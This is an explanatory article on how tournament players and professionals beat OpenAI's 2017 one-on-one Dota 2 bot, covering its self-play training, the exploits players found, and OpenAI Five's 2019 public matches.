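# How players beat OpenAI's 1v1 Dota 2 bot in 2017

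## The game, the bot and its matches against professionals

On 11 August 2017 a program built by OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, beat the Ukrainian professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at the video game Dota 2. They played one against one on the main stage of The International, the game's yearly championship, in Seattle. Visitors to the tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the program, known as "the bot", and some of them found ways to beat it.

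### The game

Dota 2, published by Valve, normally sets two teams of five against each other. Each player controls one character, called a "hero", and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Every half minute, each base sends out a wave of lane creeps, weak computer-controlled units that march towards the enemy base and attack any enemies they meet. Towers along the lanes shoot at enemies. A player who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep (a "last hit") earns gold to buy items. A player can also "deny" the opponent that gold by killing a dying creep on their own side. Each side sees only the area around its own units and buildings, and fog hides the rest.

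The 1v1 game removes most of this. It is an official mode that players call *solo mid*. *The Dota 2 Bot Competition* (2021) says that creeps appear only in the middle lane and that each side has a courier, an unarmed unit that carries items from the shop. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* lists the tournament rules. A player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying the opponent's mid tower. After ten minutes, the player with more kills wins, and last hits plus denies break a tie. The rules forbid three items (Bottle, Soul Ring and Infused Raindrop), runes, shrines and "jungling" (hunting the neutral monsters that live away from the lane). Many of these are ways to regain health or mana, the resource that spells consume.

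In every match against the bot, both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend. His main weapon is raze, a spell that deals damage at a fixed distance in front of him. It has short, medium and long-range versions, and the player aims each one by standing at the right distance and facing the target. A player who stands a few steps too near or too far will miss.

Before the first waves meet, a player can slow his own creeps by walking in front of them. The waves then collide closer to his tower, so the opponent has to come further forward to fight. Players call this the creep block, and Kotaku's *An AI Is Beating Some Of The Best Dota Players* describes it as the earliest advantage either side can gain in a 1v1 game.

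### How OpenAI built the bot

OpenAI began with a bot that followed rules a programmer wrote by hand. In Y Combinator's November 2017 podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, OpenAI's chief technology officer Greg Brockman and researcher Szymon Sidor said that one engineer spent about three months on this scripted bot, and that a learning bot then beat it after a week or two of work.

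The learning bot received numbers instead of seeing the screen. They came through an interface that Valve provides for programmers, and the bot sent its commands back the same way. According to Valve Developer Community's *Dota Bot Scripting*, a program can use this interface to get the position, mana and spell timers of every unit that a player on its team could see, but nothing about units in the fog. A neural network computed the bot's next action from these numbers. Researchers call a learned rule for choosing actions from observations a policy.

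The policy improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. The bot received rewards for winning and for intermediate measures such as health, kills and last hits. OpenAI (2018) later reported that a version trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly and reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating similar to chess's Elo, compared with 90 for the best 1v1 bot.

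The bot trained by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. Its opponents improved as it did, and nobody had to supply examples of good play. Using a single hero helped because, as Irpan pointed out in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the model had only one character to understand and the same policy could play both sides.

OpenAI knew well before the tournament that unfamiliar behaviour could defeat its agents, and it had a partial remedy. In the spring of 2017 the team trained an agent in kiting, in which a hero attacks while staying out of the enemy's reach. The agent beat scripted opponents, but humans confused it. The OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman explained in Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) that people moved in ways that had not come up in training. The team then randomised the units' health, speed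 and starting level during training to expose the agent to a wider range of situations, and it began to beat humans. When a test player later kept beating the 1v1 bot, the team increased the randomisation and the tester started to lose.

OpenAI's post *More on Dota 2* (16 August 2017) explains that the team wrote a whitelist of a few dozen item builds for the bot and picked one of them for the matches. An item build is the set and order of items that a player buys during a game. According to Sidor, the program sampled its purchases from the list during training. The policy therefore learned to use and fight against only those builds.

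OpenAI also trained the creep block separately, because it happens before the opponent comes into view. OpenAI's accounts of how the bot learned do not quite agree. The first announcement, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), which came out on the night of the Dendi match, stated that the bot learned the game "from scratch by self-play" and used no imitation learning. Five days later the fuller post disclosed the whitelist and the separate creep-block training, and described the method as self-play with small amounts of "coaching". In November Brockman said he had spent about a month training a model to copy expert players from recorded games, which is imitation learning by any usual definition. At first the model would zigzag down the lane as if blocking creeps when no creeps were there. Once it blocked reliably, a colleague refined it with reinforcement learning. Yet in June 2018 OpenAI again wrote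 that the 1v1 bot had learned entirely from self-play, without human replays.

Brockman's account is more credible because he was describing his own work in detail. Unless the team later retrained the creep block from nothing, the "from scratch" claim is wrong about the first half minute of the game. Nothing in the record contradicts the claim about the fighting that follows, with the large qualification that people had chosen the bot's rewards and the items it bought.

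### The record against professionals

Dota 2 ranks players by a matchmaking rating, or MMR. By OpenAI's figures, 15% of players were below 1,500, 58% were below 3,000 and 99.99% were below 7,500. In early June the bot beat a tester rated 1,500, and by the end of the month it was winning most games against one rated 3,000. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500. A month later the team took it to Seattle, where Brockman gave it about an even chance of success.

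| Date (August 2017) | Opponent | MMR | Score, bot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 | SumaiL | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 10 | SumaiL, against the previous day's bot | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| 11 | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 |

Four of these six players were in the top 0.01% by MMR, and Dendi was just below that. MMR mostly reflects team games, so it is only a rough guide to 1v1 strength. OpenAI considered SumaiL the best 1v1 player in the world, although Arteezy had a higher MMR.

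In total, the bot won 27 games and lost three. Pajkatt won his game with an early magic wand, an item the bot had never encountered that early in a game. SumaiL's two wins came against the previous day's version of the bot. The 11 August announcement called the bot "undefeated against many top professionals", including SumaiL, which is true only if the older version is excluded. The announcement did not mention Pajkatt.

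Several versions of the bot earned this record. After the defeat on Monday, the team stayed up all night changing the experiment while keeping what the network had already learned. They added Pajkatt's item build to the whitelist and let the bot observe whether an opponent was teleporting away, which they had not got round to including before. Training resumed on Tuesday morning and continued through the week. Sidor recalled that on any given day the bot was not yet good enough for the next day's opponent, and SumaiL's result against the older version supports this. Dendi played a still newer version, which according to OpenAI had a 60% win rate against the one SumaiL had faced, although Guinness World Records treats the two as the same.

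On stage the bot won the opening creep block within thirty seconds. Dendi, who could not predict how his opponent would play, was cautious and fell behind in last hits. After three minutes the bot had twice his total, and he died soon afterwards. In the second game he tried to copy the bot's habit of pushing the lane early. He was retreating within two minutes, died on the way back and gave up. Vice's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Bot Defeats Top Dota 2 Player at The International* noted that the bot never missed a raze and that it tricked Dendi by starting attacks and cancelling them.

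Some of the bot's skill surprised its developers. SumaiL noticed that it had started casting razes from outside the enemy's vision. A player's magic wand stores a charge when an opponent casts a spell in view, and the player can later spend the charges to recover health and mana. A raze cast from out of sight gives no charge. The OpenAI team had not known about this rule.

### The baiting habit

At one o'clock on Wednesday 9 August, three hours before Arteezy was due, the team tested its latest version of the bot and thought it was broken. During the first creep wave, the bot took a lot of damage for no apparent benefit. The semi-professional tester called it useless and ran in to show how easy it was to kill. By Brockman's account, he lost five times before he worked out how to punish the behaviour.

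The bot had learned to bait opponents into attacking by appearing weak, then turn and win the fight. OpenAI had not rewarded this directly, but it had worked in training against other copies of the bot, which chased when they should have held back. Brockman thought it was a bad strategy against a really good player. Sidor said the bot seemed to be playing on human emotions, but added that it wasn't actually doing so.

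While Arteezy was on his way, the engineers combined two bots so that Monday's version would play the first wave and the new version would take over from there. They finished twenty minutes before he arrived, and Sidor stood beside him, ready to distract him if anything silly happened at the switch. Arteezy lost three games to this hybrid. Meanwhile, the new version kept training, on the theory that copies that kept facing the bait would learn to counter it, and baiting would then stop working. After three more hours, the tester confirmed that the bot had stopped baiting, and the new version also beat Arteezy on its own.

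This is an anecdote from the developers and relies on a single tester, but the mechanism is plausible. Self-play can fix a weakness if the copies happen upon the behaviour that punishes it. Baiting met that condition because the right response was ordinary good play. Pajkatt's wand build could not have met it before Monday night, because no copy could buy a wand.

### What the staged matches could show

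Critics immediately objected that the contest was uneven. Andreas Theodorou, a games researcher at the University of Bath and an experienced Dota player, said in The Verge's *Did Elon Musk’s AI champ destroy humans at video games?* that the interface gave the bot exact distances, which humans have to estimate by eye and learn by trial and error. This is a considerable advantage with Shadow Fiend, whose razes depend on distance. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* also described the conditions as heavily favouring the bot. Fuzyll (2017) argued in *Fairness in Man vs. Machine Competitions* that the two sides were not playing the same game, since Dendi had to interpret images and move a mouse while the bot read precise values and issued commands. Fuzyll also suspected that the bot might see hidden units. Valve's documentation rules that out, but the rest of the argument does not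 depend on it.

OpenAI stressed that the bot took no more actions per minute than an average player. Irpan thought this was largely irrelevant because extra actions help little when a player controls only one character, and the computer's advantage comes from moving precisely and knowing the exact value of every health bar.

Brockman replied that judging distance is trivial for a machine to learn and had never been the focus of the research. He said the bot could have worked from the screen, but the team would then have spent its effort on computer vision, "which we already know works, so what's the benefit?" This is a sound defence of the research, but it gives less support to the claim that the bot was the better player, because a duel between Shadow Fiends depends so much on aim and timing. OpenAI conceded part of this the following year, when it gave the 1v1 bot's reaction time as 67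 milliseconds, faster than a human's, and wrote that such differences "matter most in 1v1". It still considered the contest fair enough, because people had learned from the bot and adapted to it. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, doubt that any completely fair comparison between human and machine play exists.

Whichever side of that dispute is right, 27 wins in 30 games against such opponents show that the bot was very good at the ordinary game. They are much weaker evidence of how it would cope with play that no expert would normally choose, because hardly anyone tried it. Four of the six players had only two or three games each, while SumaiL had nine and Arteezy ten. Pajkatt probed for something unfamiliar and won. When the interviewer asked in November whether the professionals had begun to discuss counter-intuitive strategies after that first win, Sidor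 said that they weren't interested in this and wanted the bot for practice. Blitz, Pajkatt, CC&C and Arteezy all expected SumaiL to figure the bot out, but he lost six games to the newest version and called it unbeatable.

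## How players at the tournament beat the bot

### Pajkatt's early wand

Pajkatt beat the bot on Monday 7 August, four days before it played Dendi. He had already lost two games to it. In the third, he bought a magic wand early, let it fill with charges, and baited the bot into attacking him. He won the fight by healing himself with the charges and with faerie fires, cheap items that instantly restore a little health.

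OpenAI explained that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played against an early wand. The wand's stored charges act as extra health, so an opponent who looks nearly beaten may have plenty left. The bot probably helped fill the wand, since every raze it cast in Pajkatt's view added a charge.

In an interview with Y Combinator, Brockman and Sidor traced the defeat to the whitelist of item builds. No build on it included an early wand, so the bot had never learned to save up charges or to fight someone who had. Sidor said that Pajkatt had collected more charges than the bot had ever seen in a game, and he called the omission a bug in the team's set-up. Brockman credited Pajkatt rather than luck, saying that he sensed the bot was weak here and pushed to see what would happen.

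The engineers changed the training program so that copies of the bot sometimes used Pajkatt's item build, rather than writing a rule about wands. The copies learned the build's effects by playing with it and against it. This change may also explain the out-of-sight razes that SumaiL noticed on Thursday. OpenAI does not connect them with Monday's fix, but the timing fits, and hiding a raze is more useful when opponents often carry a wand early.

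### The public trial

OpenAI later set up the bot at a LAN event, where people play on networked computers in one place, and let the public look for more gaps in its play. Players tried to beat it by any means possible and played more than 1,000 games. Sidor remembered about 50 computers running the bot and a "swarm of humans" who "found all the exploits". An exploit is a repeatable tactic that wins because of a particular gap in the opponent's play. Sidor said the team had expected people to find some, because the bot can only learn from what its training environment contains.

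htxt.co.za (2017) reported that after the Dendi match Valve offered 50 Shadow Fiend Arcanas, cosmetic sets that change how the character looks, to anyone at the tournament who could beat the bot. The journalist Victoria Rose posted on 12 August that players had claimed all 50 by the end of the night. Dot Esports and Farhan (2017), in *AI Bot Now Dominates 1v1 Dota 2*, report the same, except that Farhan says OpenAI offered the prizes. The htxt.co.za and Dot Esports articles both rely on Rose, and Farhan credits a reader's tip, so the three articles are not independent counts.

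The sources do not establish whether the prize challenge and the LAN event were the same occasion, which affects any estimate of how often the bot lost. None of the articles mentions a LAN event or 1,000 games, and OpenAI's post does not mention prizes. Sidor said that the LAN party came "after the event", which could mean after the Dendi match or after the whole tournament. A single occasion is the simpler reading, since both accounts describe crowds of visitors playing the same bot at the same tournament within a few days.

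OpenAI listed three types of tactics that beat the bot at the LAN event: dragging its creeps away, buying items for speed, and killing it with razes at level 1. The list leaves out baiting, which Pajkatt used on Monday and which the bot itself had picked up by Wednesday but later lost.

### Dragging the creeps away

Each side has three towers in the middle lane. The tier 1 tower stands furthest forward, and a 1v1 game ends when it falls. The tier 2 tower stands behind it, and the tier 3 tower guards the entrance to the base.

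In this tactic, the player leaves the lane, goes past the bot's forward towers and waits between the tier 2 and tier 3 towers, where the bot's creeps set out. When a wave appears, the player draws its attention so that the creeps chase the player instead of marching down the lane. The player returns half a minute later to collect the next wave too. According to OpenAI, dozens of creeps end up chasing the player around the map. An early wave has four creeps, so collecting two dozen takes six waves, or about three minutes.

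Meanwhile, the player's own creeps walk down the lane unopposed. In a normal game, the two sides' waves meet near the middle and largely destroy each other, but here the player's waves reach the bot's tier 1 tower intact and attack it. The tower shoots one creep at a time, and a new wave arrives every thirty seconds, so the tower eventually falls and the player wins without fighting the bot.

The bot did not defend its tower, although it could kill creeps well even without an opponent. OpenAI estimated that its best 1v1 bot would get about 97 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane, where the theoretical maximum is 101. The figure is an extrapolation, because the bot destroys the tower before the ten minutes are up. The absence of an opponent was therefore not enough to confuse the bot. It was more unusual for its own creeps to be missing while an enemy hero ran around behind its towers.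 Researchers call such a situation off-distribution, meaning unlike those that occurred in training.

Self-play was unlikely to produce this tactic. The bot's rewards included last hits and health, and a copy that went behind the enemy towers would have given up last hits and risked losing health to the creeps. The tactic works only if the player keeps it up for several waves, so a copy that tried the first step at random would have lost rewards without getting the benefit. This is an inference from the rewards that OpenAI described. OpenAI said only that situations very different from those the bot had encountered could still confuse it.

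OpenAI's post does not describe what the bot did while its tower was falling. Farhan says some of the winners drew the confused bot away from its tower. This may be a loose description of the same tactic or a variation on it. Either way, the tower had no defender. A human in the bot's place would notice the damage and go back to kill the attacking creeps, even without understanding the opponent's plan.

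Dragging creeps may have been the most popular way to win. A Reddit user called menohaxor, who won one of the 50 prizes, said that "the general strategy is to win by claiming first tower", htxt.co.za reported. Of OpenAI's three types, only dragging creeps aims directly at the tower. One winner's remark is thin evidence, but menohaxor was there and was describing what other players did as well.

### Buying speed

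The second type depends on two cheap items bought at the start. Wind Lace makes its owner move faster. Orb of Venom poisons whatever its owner attacks, which does slight damage and slows the target for a couple of seconds. Further attacks do not strengthen the slow, but each one restarts its duration. Dota 2 Wiki's *Orb of Venom* lists the slow as 4% for a ranged hero such as Shadow Fiend and 13% for a melee hero. These figures are from a later version of the game and may not match August 2017.

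These seemingly small effects matter in a duel between identical characters. Both Shadow Fiends had the same base speed, 315 units per second, judging by a later patch listed on the Dota 2 Wiki that lowered it to 310. At equal speed, a player who runs early enough usually escapes, because the pursuer falls behind whenever they stop to attack. A faster pursuer can stop, attack and catch up again. The poison increases this speed advantage each time an attack lands.

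OpenAI described the result as a big advantage in movement speed at level 1, which allowed a quick "first blood" (the first kill of a game). One kill does not win under the 1v1 rules, but it gives the player gold and experience while the bot is out of the lane. The player then has to use this head start to kill the bot a second time.

The bot's error here was probably similar to the one Pajkatt found. The bot had learned how far forward it could safely stand, and when to retreat, by playing against copies of itself. If those copies never opened with Wind Lace and Orb of Venom, they could not chase it down at level 1, so positions that were safe in training became unsafe against a player who bought those items. OpenAI did not say whether the whitelist lacked this pair of items. It wrote that fixing the public exploits for the 1v1 game would be similar to fixing the Pajkatt bug, which suggests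 that the fix for this exploit would be to add the two items to training.

### Razes at level 1

In the third type, the player killed the bot at level 1 by hitting it with three to five razes in a short time. OpenAI said that this took a lot of skill and that several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it.

A hero has one skill point at level 1. Putting it into raze unlocks the short, medium and long versions together, and each has its own delay before the player can cast it again. To land three quick hits, the player therefore has to hit the bot once at each distance while both characters are moving. To land a fourth or fifth, the player has to stay close enough to keep fighting until a raze is ready again.

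A single good hit was not enough. Before the patch listed on the Dota 2 Wiki, a level 1 raze dealt 100 damage, whether or not another had just hit the target. Three hits dealt 300 and five dealt 500, before magic resistance. The patch cut the base damage to 90 but added 60 for each recent hit, so three razes in a row dealt 450. The feat therefore required more accuracy in August 2017 than it would have after the patch.

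It also required the player to outshoot an opponent that had not missed a raze on stage against Dendi. "Exploit" is therefore an odd word for the tactic, since Shadow Fiend players try to land razes in every game. The bot may have had a weakness that let several players succeed in the same way. For example, its copies may have seldom died so early in training, so it took risks at level 1 that it would have avoided later. But OpenAI gave no cause, and the simpler possibility is that strong players sometimes won a fair fight.

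The players who won by this method were strong, though Dot Esports' description of those who figured out the bot's weaknesses as "non-professional players" could be misread as meaning ordinary fans. Ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 are far above those of most players and close to those of Blitz and Dendi, whom the bot had beaten that week without losing a game. The ratings don't prove that the visitors were as good as Blitz and Dendi in a duel, but they do show that the visitors weren't beginners. Dragging creeps looks much less demanding, and weaker players may well have won that way, but OpenAI did not publish the ratings of those who did.

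After a first kill, whether from razes or superior speed, the player still had to get another kill or destroy the tower to win. OpenAI did not record which usually happened.

### A trick that failed

Not every unusual strategy beat the bot. SirActionSlacks, a well-known Dota 2 commentator, tried a "courier rush", using his courier to distract the bot. OpenAI posted the game and reported that the strategy did not work.

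One attempt cannot settle much, but comparing it with the other tactics suggests that an unfamiliar situation is dangerous to the bot when its usual response also makes it lose something that decides the game. A courier cannot attack, so the bot loses little even if it wastes a few seconds on one. Dragging the creeps away leaves the tower unprotected, and extra speed changes which hero can escape the other.

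### How often the bot lost

OpenAI's post gives neither the number of games the bot lost at the LAN event nor the share of wins for each tactic. The prizes awarded for beating the bot show that it lost at least 50 games in one night. If all of those losses happened at the LAN event, and the bot played close to 1,000 games there, it lost at least 5% of them. The real figure could be much higher, since the reports don't include losses after the prizes ran out. If the prizes were won on a separate occasion, they can't be used to estimate the bot's losses at the LAN event.

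An exact count would still be hard to interpret. The players were visitors to a Dota 2 tournament who had chosen to take on the bot, some of them for a prize, and they were presumably better and more determined than the average player. They could try again after losing. They could also watch their neighbours or ask a winner how they won, so one person's discovery might account for dozens of wins. The bot's overall loss rate would mix those wins with the failed first attempts of people who knew no tricks. No source reports how often players who already understood the creep tactic won with it, which would be more informative.

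The version of the bot that the visitors faced is also uncertain. Irpan (2019) recalled that they found "all sorts of cheese strategies that worked" (cheese is players' slang for unsporting, unorthodox tricks) and added that the bot was an older version. But he was writing about the program that OpenAI had since built for the five-a-side game, so he probably meant that the whole 1v1 project was older than that program. His remark is therefore weak evidence that the public played an inferior version of the bot that beat Dendi.

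The basic finding still holds, because a tactic needs to work only a few times to show that the gap exists, and OpenAI described the methods itself despite having an incentive to play down the defeats. Brockman said the bot would stop falling for these tactics once it had learned them, but OpenAI published no rematch against them.

### Professionals who practised

After the tournament, OpenAI let more professionals play the bot, and some of them streamed their games. Brockman said in November that people typically couldn't beat it at all at first, but could get "pretty good" if they kept playing long enough. He put the highest win rate against the bot at about 20%. Sidor thought it might be 30%, and said that player had played hundreds of games. Both were speaking from memory, and Brockman still planned to pull and analyse the statistics.

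Sidor said this professional had become essentially as good as the bot at what the bot was doing, rather than finding strategies to exploit, as the interviewer had assumed. The team found this extremely surprising. Sidor's description is generous, since the player was still losing at least 70% of his games. He played the normal contest of last hits and razes and needed hundreds of games to win a minority of them, whereas the visitors looked for situations in which the bot's skill did not matter, and some succeeded within one evening.

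We therefore can't infer from his win rate whether the bot had become harder to trick. The professionals wanted practice for playing against people, and dragging creeps around the map is poor preparation for that. Sidor remembered one player who eventually beat the bot and declared it useless, but calmed down within ten minutes and decided it would improve his training a lot. Arteezy told Brockman that playing the bot had helped him focus, because last-hitting had become so routine.

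OpenAI's semi-professional tester, who had also played the bot hundreds of times, learned a specific manoeuvre from it. In a game against Arteezy, he was behind throughout and kept losing last hits by about half a second. As a last resort, he copied what the bot had repeatedly done to him. He pushed several waves of creeps at Arteezy, forced him away from his tower, kept some healing in reserve and went in for the kill. The manoeuvre worked, and Arteezy said afterwards that another professional, Paparazi, had once done the same to him, but that few people played that way.

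## What the defeats were taken to show, and the public test of 2019

In its post of 16 August 2017, OpenAI treated the visitors' wins as a warning about its next project, a system to play the normal game with five players a side. That system would have to handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen". Outside researchers drew a broader lesson about self-play.

### The brittleness argument

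An agent trained by self-play learns only from situations that its own copies create. As the copies improve, they stop making losing moves, and the situations those moves lead to become rare in training. Training corrects the policy's mistakes in common situations but does little to correct them in rare or unseen ones. Because the policy is a neural network, it still outputs an action in an unfamiliar situation, but training has not tested whether that action is good. A human opponent can create such a situation on purpose and repeat it for as long as it works.

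Even if the argument is right, a policy can play well in some unfamiliar situations. OpenAI Five, the five-player successor to the 1v1 bot, trained only with copies of itself as teammates. When humans took over some of the heroes on its team, it still cooperated with them, and OpenAI (2019) was very surprised by how well this worked.

How much self-play helps against other opponents seems to depend on the game. *PillagerBench* (2025) describes a language-model agent that played 20 consecutive games against an identical copy in each of two Minecraft contests, with tests against built-in opponents along the way. In one contest, where the opponent's strategy has little effect on a team's own objectives, the agent's average result in those tests improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15 games. In the other, where the opponent's strategy matters much more, it fell from 3 points ahead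 to 5.2 behind after 20. The experiment was small, with three repeats and one test game per opponent at each stage. The contrast is relevant to the Dota bot because last-hitting is much the same skill against any opponent, while defending a tower depends on what the opponent is trying to do.

### Exploitability

A win rate is an average over the opponents who happened to play. Exploitability measures how much the best counter-strategy gains against a fixed policy, compared with what perfect play would guarantee. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) explains that the difference matters because an agent can do well against people at first and then badly once they adapt to it. The paper estimates exploitability in two ways, by training an opponent against the agent and by letting experts play it repeatedly. The games at The International in 2017 were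 an informal version of the second method.

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play in a program that leaves out scissors, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Paper beats rock and draws with itself, so the agent learns to play paper every time and never loses in training. A human who can play scissors beats it every time. Perfect play in the full game means choosing each move with equal probability, which guarantees an average of 0. The exploitability of "always paper" is therefore 1, the highest possible.

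Training has made this agent easier to exploit. Before training, it might have chosen rock or paper at random. The best reply to that is paper, which wins half the time and draws the other half, for an average gain of 0.5. Getting better at the game it was trained on has doubled the agent's exploitability in the game that people play. Practising against older copies would not help, because none of them ever played scissors.

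OpenAI's item whitelist left out the early wand in the same way. Both sides in the 1v1 game have the same hero and essentially the same position, so two perfect players should each win about half of their games. If a player who knew the creep-dragging tactic could beat the bot almost every time, the bot was close to maximally exploitable despite its 27–3 record against professionals.

### Which of the 2017 tactics the argument explains

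Pajkatt's wand is the clearest case. Dragging the creeps away also fits well, although nothing prevented the copies from trying that tactic. They apparently never found a reason to use it.

Because of that difference, OpenAI's view that the public exploits could be fixed like the wand problem is plausible for the speed items but less so for creep dragging, where there is no item to add. The engineers would have needed training opponents that went behind the towers and stayed there for several waves, either because they were scripted to or because a new reward made it worthwhile.

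The speed items probably fit the argument too, but less well. OpenAI's training randomised the units' speed, so the bot had presumably faced faster opponents, but it may never have faced one that used extra speed and a slowing attack to chase it from the start of the game.

The level 1 razes fit this argument poorly, because self-play should have covered that kind of fighting best. The argument could include them if the players had found some unusual pattern of movement, but without evidence of one, the same supposition could explain any defeat.

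### The Smash Bros. precedent

Something similar had happened to another bot six months earlier. In February 2017, *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) described a bot for a Nintendo fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. Like the Dota bot, it received the state of the game as numbers and had learned only one character. It trained against old versions of itself for two weeks, and the researchers then took it to two major tournaments. It had more kills than deaths against each of the ten ranked professionals listed in the paper, with a total of 65 to 36.

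One player beat the bot just by crouching at the edge of the stage. The bot stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suggested that its training had lacked diversity, since it had trained against old copies of itself, which would never have behaved so oddly. They did not test this by adding crouching opponents to the training. Still, the case fits the brittleness argument better than most of the Dota defeats do. Crouching takes no skill and deals no damage, so the bot's own response must have caused the loss.

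Another experiment in the same paper shows that trained agents can find such gaps too. A different agent, trained against the game's built-in computer opponent, learned to stand near the edge and lure that opponent into killing itself.

A later case comes from Toribash, a game of hand-to-hand combat. *ToriLLE* (2018) reports that two experienced players could throw self-play agents off the stage without resistance, because the agents had never seen the move in training. The players considered the agents decent and clearly better than a novice, but the agents were much weaker than the Dota bot, so their defeats are weaker evidence about agents that can beat professionals.

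### Would the bot fall for the same trick twice?

On 14 August 2017, two days before OpenAI published its list of exploits, The Verge quoted Andreas Theodorou, the games researcher who had criticised the bot's access to exact distances. He said that players had beaten the bot by going "outside the box a bit" and that "it didn't look like the bot was flexible enough". The Verge added that these tactics wouldn't have fazed a human. It put the objection to Brockman, who countered, in the article's paraphrase, that the bot wouldn't fall for the strategies again once it had learned them.

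Some evidence supports Brockman. No source reports another defeat by an early wand after the engineers' fix, and continued self-play removed the baiting habit. Humans also often lose to a trick they haven't seen before. *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, written before a match in August 2018, points out that cheese strategies are hard to fight the first time but easy to counter afterwards. Professional teams save such strategies for decisive games.

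But a human who loses a tower to creep dragging can respond differently in the next game, or even before the tower falls. The bot's policy did not change while it played the public, so the same trick could beat it again a few minutes later on the next computer. The bot could learn to counter a trick only after somebody had found it, the engineers had worked out how to put it into training, and the training had run. This can work case by case, but it does not protect the bot against tricks that nobody has found yet. Nobody can list everything missing from a Dota 2 bot's training, as the designer can in rock-paper-scissors, where only one move is missing.

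OpenAI had a broader remedy than patching. It could randomise the training games, which had already helped against its test players and didn't require the engineers to understand anyone's tactics. Sahni (2018), in *OpenAI Five and the limits of self-play*, doubted that this would be enough. Randomising a hero's speed or health varies the games arbitrarily, whereas a human opponent chooses a strategy because it works against this particular bot. Sahni thought that playing against older copies of the bot had a similar limit, since they are usually weaker than the current one and all come from the same training run. Sahni cited the 1v1 bot as an example, because players had found ways to counter it within the same event.

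Sahni was writing shortly after OpenAI Five had lost to two professional teams at The International 2018, and also drew on the program's estimates of its chances of winning. Earlier that month, those estimates had correctly favoured the program against a weaker team. Against the professionals, they put its chances high for the first 20 to 35 minutes of games it went on to lose. Sahni suggested that the professionals played in a style the program had never encountered. That is possible, but estimates learned from games between equal copies of the program would also be too high against a team that was simply better.

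### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a different hero. It trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, two games to none. OpenAI attributed the improvement since the previous summer's defeats mainly to eight times more training compute, rather than to a new method. The result shows that the two defeats of 2018 were weak evidence of the method's limits. It doesn't refute Sahni's argument, since Sahni had conceded that self-play might eventually beat the best humans.

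OpenAI had also changed the training in ways relevant to the 2017 exploits. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain that a script bought Five's items, with a standard set for each hero. During training, the program randomly swapped, added or removed some of them. The copies therefore met combinations that no engineer had written down, which made another gap like the early wand less likely. The researchers acknowledge that a team with random items will usually play worse than one with a carefully designed set. Five would have encountered many strange purchases in training, but fewer that someone had chosen for a good reason.

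Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions to prevent what OpenAI called "strategy collapse". For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent that can play all three moves but trains only against its latest copy may switch from paper to scissors, then to rock, then back to paper, each time forgetting how to deal with older opponents. Keeping those opponents in training discourages this cycle, but it does not expose the agent to a move that no copy has ever made. The Smash Bros. bot had also trained against old copies. OpenAI did not say whether the 1v1 bot had done so.

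OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that Five used the randomisations written for the 1v1 bot, plus a new one that assigned heroes to random lanes and penalised them for leaving. A later comparison found that the new one helped little. Berner and colleagues did not run a similar test of whether randomising items or playing against past versions made Five harder to exploit.

Before the public could test Five, the AI researcher Mike Cook warned that it might struggle with situations that had not come up in self-play. According to Canaan and colleagues, his examples were unusual hero line-ups and "creep pulling". OpenAI had used that name for the creep dragging of 2017, but pulling in the five-player game is a different, ordinary technique. A player leads neutral monsters into the path of their own lane creeps, which stop to fight them, and the opponents lose the chance to earn gold and experience from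 those creeps. Cook's warning is therefore not evidence that the visitors' trick also worked on Five.

### The public test

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against Five online in the OpenAI Five Arena. The company said it had known that the 1v1 bot "would be exploitable through clever strategies" and wanted to find out how exploitable Five was. Berner and colleagues gave the same reason, noting that beating the world champions does not prove that an agent can cope with everything the wider community might try.

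Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215, or 99.4%, and lost 42 to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. People often quit when they were losing, sometimes as soon as both teams had picked their heroes, but a few left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. That figure probably understates its strength, since most of the teams that quit would presumably have lost. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate, which includes abandoned games.

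The first human victory came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. Vice's *We Will Win*, published while Arena was still running, says that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won the game in about 45 minutes. Another winning team's game suggested that Five was bad at handling split-pushing, in which a team attacks along several lanes at once. The Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström, who was on that team, pointed out that the bots were locked: "They are not learning, but we humans are." Players were sharing what they learned on Reddit and Discord.

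Brockman told Vice that the winning teams exploited every weakness, including some in the scripted parts of the program. They gradually built up resources and never gave Five a fair fight. This is much harder than dragging a few waves of creeps around the map, because a team has to avoid bad fights for most of a long game.

The results do not suggest that sharing these discoveries helped ordinary teams very much. When Vice published its article, Five had won 1,923 games and lost nine, a loss rate of just under 0.5%. The rate in the remaining games was about 0.6%, but that includes one team's ten wins in a row. Brockman said at the time of Vice's count that nobody had yet beaten Five twice in a row, so at least nine of those ten wins came later. Without them, the later loss rate was about the same as the earlier one.

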